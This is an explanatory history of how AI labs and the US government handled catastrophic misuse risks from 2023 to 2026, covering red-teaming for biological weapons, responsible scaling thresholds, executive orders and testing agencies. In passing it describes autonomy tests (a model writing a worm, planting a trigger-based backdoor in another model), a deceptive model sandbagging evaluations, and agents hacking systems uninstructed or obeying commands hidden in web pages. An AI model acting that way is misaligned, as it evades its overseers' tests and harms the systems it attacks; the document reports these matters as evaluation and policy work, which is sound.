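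Gryphon wrote several dozen questions covering the whole route to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to choosing a target. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. A team member who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level.

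In its most informative experiment, Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and one a year later might have come after models could truly help an attacker.

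This is direct evidence that the models were improving at the dangerous task itself, not just at exams. It is weaker evidence of danger, because it concerns the models' answers and not what anyone could do with them. Casagrande said a major shortcoming of the work was that it lacked a large enough comparison between people with and without a model. The labs were also his company's clients, and he gave no figures for the improvement.

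In response, Anthropic adjusted its training so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless biology, partly through constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. It also added classifiers that made it harder to collect the several expert-level answers an attacker would need. Gryphon later held workshops with more than 20 experts to expand the list of things that models should refuse to help with. The list came to include destroying an ecosystem and disrupting laboratories that study dangerous pathogens.

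### Amodei's forecast to the Senate

The day before Anthropic published its account, Amodei presented the findings to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He considered bias, privacy problems and misinformation to be present already. In two to three years, he expected misuse for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. The long-term risk was systems that acted with much more autonomy and that people might fail to control.

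Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the middle group, which he said had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons*, 2023).

Amodei's forecast had two parts. The first was that some steps towards a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. The second was about how fast models were improving. He suggested measuring a model's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, while chip speed doubled every one to two years and efficiency doubled every year. On those figures, the product grows by a factor of about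 6 to 20 each year.

Computing power was growing very fast, but that didn't show that models would be able to fill in the missing steps after two or three more years of growth. Nobody had a formula for converting computing power into reliable advice on biology. Amodei called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation", and he based it on the observation that bigger and newer models had done better so far. Anthropic first switched on stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025, as a precaution, a little less than two years after the hearing.

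The testimony also shows that Amodei now ranked the risks differently. In 2016, he and his co-authors had thought that systems which only advised people could do relatively limited harm. In 2023 he observed that most systems still only conversed with users, but he now thought that such systems might soon help someone kill a great many people. Models had become knowledgeable before they became autonomous, so misuse looked like the nearer danger. Amodei didn't present this as a change of mind, but it explains the shift toward misuse more simply than any new theory of what safety means.

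There is little sign that a government asked for the biology project. Anthropic approached Gryphon and then briefed US officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting", according to Amodei. The six months of work were finished or nearly finished by 21 July, when Anthropic and other companies made testing commitments at the White House.

### Practice for later risks

Anthropic argued that the biology work would also help with alignment. To deal with a risk such as deception, a developer has to identify an ability that future models shouldn't have, find a way to measure it, and then remove it or make it harmless. Testing for biological weapons involves the same steps, so a lab that practices them on a danger biologists already understand should be better at dealing with models that mislead their developers.

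Amodei gave the senators a political version of this argument. He said the long-term risks were real but too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly, and that it might be best to start with nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". National security was a suitable place to start because governments already knew the subject and employed people who could help.

The argument is strongest on measurement. Researchers in both areas need to get the best performance out of a model, turn an expert's judgement into a repeatable test, and detect dangerous abilities before the model is widely used. Securing a model's weights also helps in both areas, because it makes it harder for a thief to steal them or for the model to copy itself.

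It is weaker on deception. A model that knows some virology has no particular reason to hide it, while a deceptive model might do badly in a test on purpose. Later in 2023, Anthropic warned that a more advanced misaligned model might conceal its abilities. A filter that stops users from asking about pathogens also does nothing about a model whose own aims are wrong.

Even so, the argument gave alignment researchers a reason to treat misuse as part of their field. Participants at the 2017 workshop on malicious use had feared that these researchers would avoid the topic. By late 2023, Anthropic was telling the UK government that this kind of red-teaming was a core area of its research, and that a former UK official on its technical staff was starting a new team to speed it up.

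The team's work soon included autonomy. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) lists CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous AI as the main topics of the same programme. It also explains how an expert's probing becomes a test that engineers can run on every new model. The expert tries out questions freely, then settles on the ones that work. A language model writes hundreds or thousands of variations, which software can use to test each new model far more thoroughly than a person could.

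### From test results to triggers

A test is of limited use if nobody has agreed what to do when a model passes it. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had proposed that developers base decisions about training, release and security on such tests. The paper, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and several universities and institutes, distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do severe harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to.

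A dangerous-capability evaluation can serve people who worry about either misuse or misalignment, as the phishing task in GPT-4's tests had already shown.

ARC Evals, the part of ARC that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, proposed rules for AI companies. The group later became a separate organisation, METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that a developer state which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, how it would test for them, and when it would stop until its protections improved. The two worked examples were help with biological weapons, a misuse risk, and autonomous replication, a misalignment risk.

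Karnofsky (2024), who had helped develop if-then commitments, later explained their appeal in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* with the example of a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who never expects one can agree on what a company should do if one appears. The first person gets protections soon, and the second thinks the company has agreed to little more than running some tests.

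The three labs' frameworks drew on much of the same earlier work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind thanked ARC Evals (later renamed METR) for advice, and OpenAI linked to that group's proposal. Farquhar and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote "Model evaluation for extreme risks", later worked on Google DeepMind's framework.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covers only catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy names two likely sources: people misusing a model, and a model that acts and spreads by itself against its designers' wishes.

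Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), borrowing from the levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 is for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable, or add too little beyond what a search engine provides, to make much difference. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its latest model, at ASL-2. The company promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

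A model reaches ASL-3 if it meets either of two conditions. It meets the misuse condition if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, by giving dangerous abilities to more people, lowering the cost of an attack or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic measured the increase against the risk that already exists with search engines and textbooks.

It deliberately left other companies' language models out of that baseline. Otherwise, once one company had released a dangerous model, every competitor could release an equally dangerous one and claim that it added no risk.

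The autonomy condition is that the model shows early signs of being able to replicate itself. For this condition Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals, set out a concrete test of five provisional tasks, each meant to take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model has to write a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and spread it across a small test network with almost no defences. In another, it has to retrain an open-source language model to insult anyone who asks its birthday and otherwise behave normally. The model gets ten attempts at each task and passes if it succeeds once. It reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of the tasks.

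For both conditions, Anthropic counted what a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of its original training. Someone who stole the weights could probably remove the model's trained refusals for less than that, so refusals alone don't keep a dangerous model below ASL-3.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and every time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company aimed to set the tests so that they would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the danger point. This works if the factor of six is right, but Anthropic had no established way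 to estimate how much more effective compute a model with a given test score would need before it could help someone make a biological weapon.

If tests place a model at ASL-3, Anthropic must secure its weights before training it further, so that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal them and even a government would find theft expensive. Before letting anyone use the model, Anthropic must have leading experts attack the system with all its safeguards on. After at least dozens of hours on each topic, the experts must have failed to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must also run classifiers to detect misuse, keep records for at least 30 days and quickly fix any serious jailbreak.

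If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If it discovered that a model had already passed the next level, it had to lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. It allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

Most of these duties are about misuse, even when a model qualifies through the autonomy condition. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the real world or to steal its own weights. It saw a greater danger in a person stealing the weights and using the model as a weapon. Some of the work addressed both misuse and autonomy. For example, the company planned to monitor its internal records for harmful use by staff and for unexpected attempts by an AI system to act in the real world.

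### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI announced a Preparedness team in 2023, separate from the team working on aligning superintelligence. It told the organisers of the UK's AI safety summit that, beyond the challenge of alignment, it expected increasingly severe risks from misuse. In a written statement to a Senate forum, Aleksander Madry, who led the new team, said it would start with persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy.

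These became the four categories of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both without and with safeguards. It may release a model only if every rating with safeguards is medium or lower, and may develop it further only if every such rating is high or lower.

The CBRN levels depend on who the model helps. A model is low-risk if it is about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and medium-risk if it meaningfully helps experts create a known threat. It is high-risk if it enables someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat, and critical if it enables anyone to do so. A model can also reach the top two levels by helping experts invent new threats.

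OpenAI planned to judge this partly by comparing people who had a search engine and GPT with people who had only a search engine. Its published example results were invented, with an X in place of each percentage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but found it vague in several places. The "critical" thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy seemed too high to him.

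*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's equivalent on 17 May 2024. The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets seven "critical capability levels" in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In biosecurity, one level covers helping a non-expert with known threats and another covers helping an expert develop new ones. The company planned to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold. It listed possible protections but did not commit to a particular one at each level.

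| Framework | Misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | One condition, covering CBRN and cyber threats | One condition, self-replication in the laboratory |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Three categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion | One category: model autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Two domains with four levels: biosecurity, cybersecurity | Two domains with three levels: autonomy, machine learning research |

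That makes six entries for misuse and four for autonomy, if AI research counts as autonomy, as it does in OpenAI's framework. But the labs often had misuse in mind under autonomy too. OpenAI's first reason for worrying about autonomous models was that people could use them for large-scale misuse, although it also mentioned models that escape or improve themselves. Google DeepMind defined both its autonomy and machine learning domains as misuse risks. It left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people, to future versions of its framework.

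The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had no threshold specifically for misalignment. Even when describing a model that rents computers and runs copies of itself, the lab focused mainly on what bad actors might do with it. The lab's agenda later treated misuse and misalignment as separate risks.

### Why misuse suited thresholds

A lab can describe the people who might misuse its models. Anthropic started with attackers who had no state behind them, such as terrorists and criminal hackers. A lab can estimate how much such people know, recruit volunteers with similar training and test how they perform. Labs had no escaped AI systems to study in the same way. Anthropic modeled its ASLs on laboratory biosafety levels, but noted that the highest biosafety levels cover germs that exist, whereas the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built.

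Karnofsky described an ideal experiment in which reasonably talented people without expertise try to make and release a weapon, some with the model and others without it, so that the two groups can be compared. Nobody should run it, but researchers can approximate it with a harmless organism that is just as hard to work with.

Researchers can do some of the work before a dangerous model exists. Karnofsky suggested letting one group of volunteers exchange messages with a human expert playing a future AI system, while another group works without help. If the expert makes no difference, then a model that gives expert advice may not be as dangerous as people fear. If the expert does help, researchers can find where in the messages and turn those moments into quick tests for real models.

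A virologist can tell whether a model's advice about a virus is correct. As Karnofsky pointed out, most of the tests in use were easier than making a weapon, so a low score was more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer a biologist's questions is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that answers them all may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Such tests are enough for a threshold, because an AI lab mainly needs to know when it can safely continue.

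Misuse remained hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy set out tasks, a pass mark and a budget of about $1,000 per attempt for its autonomy condition, but its misuse condition said only that a model would "substantially increase" risk. Anthropic said it was still working on the biological tests, and that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic, which abilities mattered and how large an increase in risk would be too much. It could publish an autonomy task, but a detailed biological test might itself be useful to an attacker.

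Misuse was therefore easier to describe than to measure. Nearly everyone understands why a company shouldn't sell a product that teaches people to make a plague, and people could agree on that without agreeing on whether AI systems would ever have aims of their own. Chemical and biological weapons were also the first two items in a list of possible tripwires from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which covered nearly all the earlier proposals.

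### Did the labs choose what they could measure?

A sceptic could say that the labs set their thresholds where they had tests, not where the danger was greatest. Anthropic came close to admitting this when it wrote that it had focused on the catastrophes it thought most likely to come first and for which it expected to be able to "design reasonable assessments". Only the first of these reasons concerns how dangerous a risk is.

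*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this objection further. It suggests that if people had written such commitments in 2020, they might have promised to halt development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the post, models have since done this or come close to it, so companies should pause.

In the labs' defense, all three had thresholds for autonomy. Anthropic's autonomy threshold was the most concrete part of its policy, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with particular help on it, so outside experts contributed in that area too. OpenAI went further and said it would need dependable evidence that any model that reached the critical level was aligned well enough not to start critically dangerous tasks without explicit instructions.

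But an autonomy test measures what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. Shevlane and colleagues had called for evaluations of both, and the labs based their thresholds almost entirely on capability. The reply shows that the labs hadn't forgotten about loss of control, but it doesn't answer the complaint that misaligned behaviour itself didn't trigger any action.

There was a decent reason to leave deception out of the frameworks. A rule against anything that looks like deception would have stopped GPT-4 because of the TaskRabbit episode, although ARC's researchers had set it that task. A useful rule would have to separate deception that someone has prompted from deception that reflects a model's own aims, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable test for this. This supports the objection that measurability shaped the frameworks, but a threshold that nobody could measure wouldn't have protected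 anyone either. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its true aims from its developers, to version 2.0 of its framework.

### What the thresholds required of researchers

A lab that has promised to stop at a threshold needs working safeguards before its models reach it. That requirement changed the status of misuse work more than the tests did. OpenAI could enforce its old rules for paying customers by banning anyone who broke them, and keep selling access to everyone else, but under the new frameworks an unsolved technical problem could delay its next model.

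Karnofsky noted that people could still use jailbreaks to get language models to cooperate with nearly any request, and that nobody knew how to make the models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing almost everything. He quoted Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams, among others, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had until then been mostly a concern of alignment researchers. Google DeepMind described its strictest level of protection, at which nobody can access a dangerous ability, as an open research problem.

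The promises depended on the companies' willingness to keep them. Anthropic's board could change its policy, and at OpenAI the chief executive made the final decision unless the board overruled it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature, but also said the company was adopting the whole policy unilaterally. METR, which had done more than anyone to promote such policies, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want governments to treat them as a substitute for regulation.

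## What the US government has asked of labs, 2023–2026

Two months before Anthropic published its thresholds in September 2023, the White House asked the biggest AI companies to test whether their models could help with weapons. The request was part of the voluntary commitments that President Biden's administration announced on 21 July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names the seven companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

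### The July 2023 commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the companies' eight promises in full. The most relevant here is to red-team every major new model, using both their own staff and outside experts. They agreed to pay particular attention to whether a model made it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They would also look at hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published four months earlier, had already covered nearly all of this.

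The White House made an allowance for hacking that it did not make for biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It noted that a model that finds software flaws is also useful to people who fix them, so companies might reasonably leave that ability in.

The companies also promised to advance "ongoing research in AI safety". The text's two examples are interpretability and making AI systems more robust against misuse. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had listed abuse as a neighbouring topic in 2016, but by 2023 the White House and the companies counted work against misuse as safety research, without justifying the choice.

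Several of the other promises also helped against misuse. The companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models against thieves and disloyal staff, reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, and work towards telling each other and governments about attempts to get around safeguards.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. They set no standard that a model had to meet in testing, and companies did not promise to withhold a model if its results were alarming. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step but said that binding regulation had to follow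 (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

### Executive Order 14110

Part of what Scharre wanted came three months later, when Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and can't create new law, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. The order covers jobs, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, among other subjects. Its main demands on AI developers concern what it calls a "dual-use foundation model".

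To fit the definition, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data and be useful for many purposes. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The White House gave three examples of such dangers:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
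- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The weapons and cyberattack examples are about misuse. The example about evading control is closest to misalignment, although its wording is loose enough to include a person who uses a model to hide something from a supervisor. Biden's officials thus put both dangers into one legal definition, much as OpenAI had tested for both in one round.

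A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities, because the government wanted to know what the model could do if those safeguards failed. OpenAI had followed similar reasoning in its weapons tests, and Anthropic in its thresholds.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such a model or showed that they intended to. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attack, and their red-team results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation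 of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order required a company to report only the tests it had conducted, so in the early months a company that had tested nothing had no results to send. A lab that found its model could coach a novice through making a pathogen had to tell the government, but the order gave the government no power to stop the lab from releasing the model.

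### Who had to report

Nobody can know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, so the White House used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

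The order's third threshold applied to computing clusters. Owners had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general limit in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, and the biological limit in about 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

The order doesn't explain why the biological limit is a thousand times lower. A plausible reason is that a model trained on DNA uses no computing power to learn unrelated subjects, so it could become dangerous at a much smaller size. Even the lower limit would almost certainly have missed the drug-discovery model MegaSyn, which worked with chemicals, not biological sequences.

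A fixed limit also gets weaker as training methods improve. That July, Amodei had told the Senate that training efficiency was doubling every year. If that rate held, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using only an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have to report it. Biden's officials seem to have foreseen this, since the order required the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly.

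It is hard to establish whether any model passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force, because companies reported to the government privately and leading labs rarely disclose how much computing power they use. The best-known candidate is xAI's Grok 3, which outside researchers generally believe passed that threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump rescinded the order, so much of the training probably took place while the reporting requirement still applied. The order could have had some effect even if no model passed the threshold while it was in force, because companies had to report training runs of that size when they planned them.

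### What the order asked of the government

Biden also gave federal agencies several tasks on misuse. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and had to consult AI labs and outside testers. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models produced nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and develop guardrails against them. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

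The order also covered sales of synthetic DNA, which no AI lab controls. Companies make DNA to a customer's specification, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might buy parts of the virus's DNA from them. The White House told officials to draw up a system for screening purchases and customers, and told agencies that fund biology research to make their grant holders buy only from suppliers that used it. Checks by suppliers, like the one a GPT-4 tester met when trying to buy a chemical, can still work if a model fails to refuse a dangerous request.

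### The US AI Safety Institute

The government also began testing models itself. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit of NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and left out other frontier labs. The institute tested some models jointly with its British counterpart.

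In October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* formally made the US AI Safety Institute the labs' main government contact for voluntary testing. Its section on safety opens with risks from "deliberate misuse and accidents", the two categories that the 2016 list had kept apart. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. The tests had to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could do these things.

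The memorandum's most distinctive requirement was classified testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, had to develop fast tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, had to do the same for nuclear and radiological weapons, using classified weapons data where necessary. The department had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it and, where appropriate, test modified versions that might perform better.

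Labs can't properly test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons by themselves. They can hire virologists to check answers about viruses, but much of the information needed to check an answer about bomb design is secret, and a lab can't simply hire someone who knows it to do the checking. Government testing may therefore be the only serious kind available.

International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so classified tests of how well AI can design them could look like a violation. The White House therefore asked for a plan to make sure that nobody mistook evaluations and simulations for the development of offensive weapons.

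The 180 days ended in April 2025, after Biden had left office. Trump had rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. His administration kept the institute and most of its misuse work, but dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that CAISI had agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

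### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). By then AI models had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old, and officials feared that criminals and hostile states would use such models to attack hospitals, banks and utilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump had refused to sign a nearly identical order less than two weeks earlier because he worried it would stifle innovation. The only substantive change was to shorten the government's early access to models from up to 90 days to up to 30.

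The order tells several agencies to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may ask for the government's help in choosing those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the White House added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models.

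This definition of a dangerous model is narrower than Biden's. It omits chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, deception and self-replication. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collected comments from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman thought the definition should also cover CBRN weapons and models that speed up AI research on their own, because otherwise the government might notice those dangers only after they had arrived. He also worried that 30 days was too short, since outside testers had already struggled to reach conclusions in the time labs gave them. O'Brien wanted the order to cover models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable.

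The Congressional Research Service exaggerated the change when it described the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Two of the three dangers in Biden's definition were already about misuse, and Trump's officials were worried about models that people could use to attack other software. The government had narrowed its interest in misuse to the kind that was most visible at the time.

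The government also had more power over labs than the order's voluntary language suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A lab that knows this may not feel entirely free to decline an invitation to share its next model.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had not published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders couldn't tell what the labs had been offered or what score counted as dangerous.

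### The autumn of 2026

By September, the public was reading about AI agents that broke into computer systems nobody had told them to attack. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also agreed to make sure models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which is a fairly plain description of misalignment, and to let an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. The accord brought biology and chemistry back into what the government asked of labs, less than four months after Executive Order 14409 left them out.

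Federal guidance then separated the two problems again. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident.

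The distinction is sensible because the remedies differ. A company needs to keep a criminal's commands out if its agent obeyed them, but has to find out why if the agent acted by itself. Many of the measures the agencies recommend would help in both cases, such as giving agents as little access as possible, restricting their network connections and having a quick way to shut them down.

Work on chemical misuse also continued. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions developed with the government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure might produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half of the questions right, while the best got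 about two-thirds. More worryingly, models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The scores measure how accurate the answers are, not how much they would help a novice.

By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, Trump had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lasted days and his replacement a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems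 performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared the centre might soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House didn't answer specific questions, so it isn't clear how much the arrangement has changed the centre's work.

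### Which came first

The two labs that took up misuse earliest did so before the government asked for it, which suggests that government demand didn't cause them to start.

| Date | Labs | US government |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI begins recruiting experts on chemical and biological risks | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes its weapons tests of GPT-4 | |
| First half of 2023 | Anthropic tests its model with biosecurity experts | |
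| July 2023 | Anthropic publishes an account of those tests | Voluntary commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first thresholds | Eight more companies join |
| October 2023 | | Executive Order 14110 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its thresholds | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its thresholds | |
| October 2024 | | National security memorandum |

OpenAI started almost a year before the July commitments, and Anthropic's biology project was over or nearly over when it signed them. Anthropic also says it advocated the commitments, so it had pressed for the request it then agreed to.

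There is little sign that an official asked for either lab's first tests, but the dates don't rule out less direct government influence. Companies sometimes act early because they expect regulation, and the White House had been interested in AI and chemical weapons since at least March 2022, when it contacted the researchers behind MegaSyn.

It is harder to judge whether the government prompted the thresholds, because they came after the July 2023 commitments. But those commitments covered only testing and reporting. The idea that a lab should stop when a model scored too high came from ARC Evals and the labs themselves, and no US government document of this period required it.

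The dates are much less conclusive for the other companies. Google signed the commitments ten months before Google DeepMind published its framework, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft signed before publishing any thresholds. A company that had given weapons little thought now had to find biologists and decide what to ask them because of its promise to the president. This was probably the largest effect of the July commitments, although nobody can measure how many of these companies would have started this work anyway.

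Government demand also made misuse work harder for labs to drop. A lab's misuse team competes with product teams for people and computing power, and its case is stronger if the company has signed a public promise or expects officials to test its next model. The reporting duty had legal force for about a year at most, while the testing agreements, which were never legally binding, continued after the administration that negotiated them left office.

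### The complaint about funders

Some critics agreed that the labs had influenced Washington, and objected to that influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Executive Order 14110.

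Critics quoted by Politico objected that this money pushed officials towards speculative catastrophes, such as AI-designed plagues, and away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. They also suspected that the resulting rules would suit the leading labs, which could afford to comply when smaller rivals couldn't. The personal connections were close. Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then commitments behind the labs' thresholds, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president.

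Horizon and RAND both had an obvious interest in defending their work. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk or use them to pursue particular policies. RAND's president told his staff that security agencies were already deeply concerned about catastrophic risks and had asked RAND for analysis.

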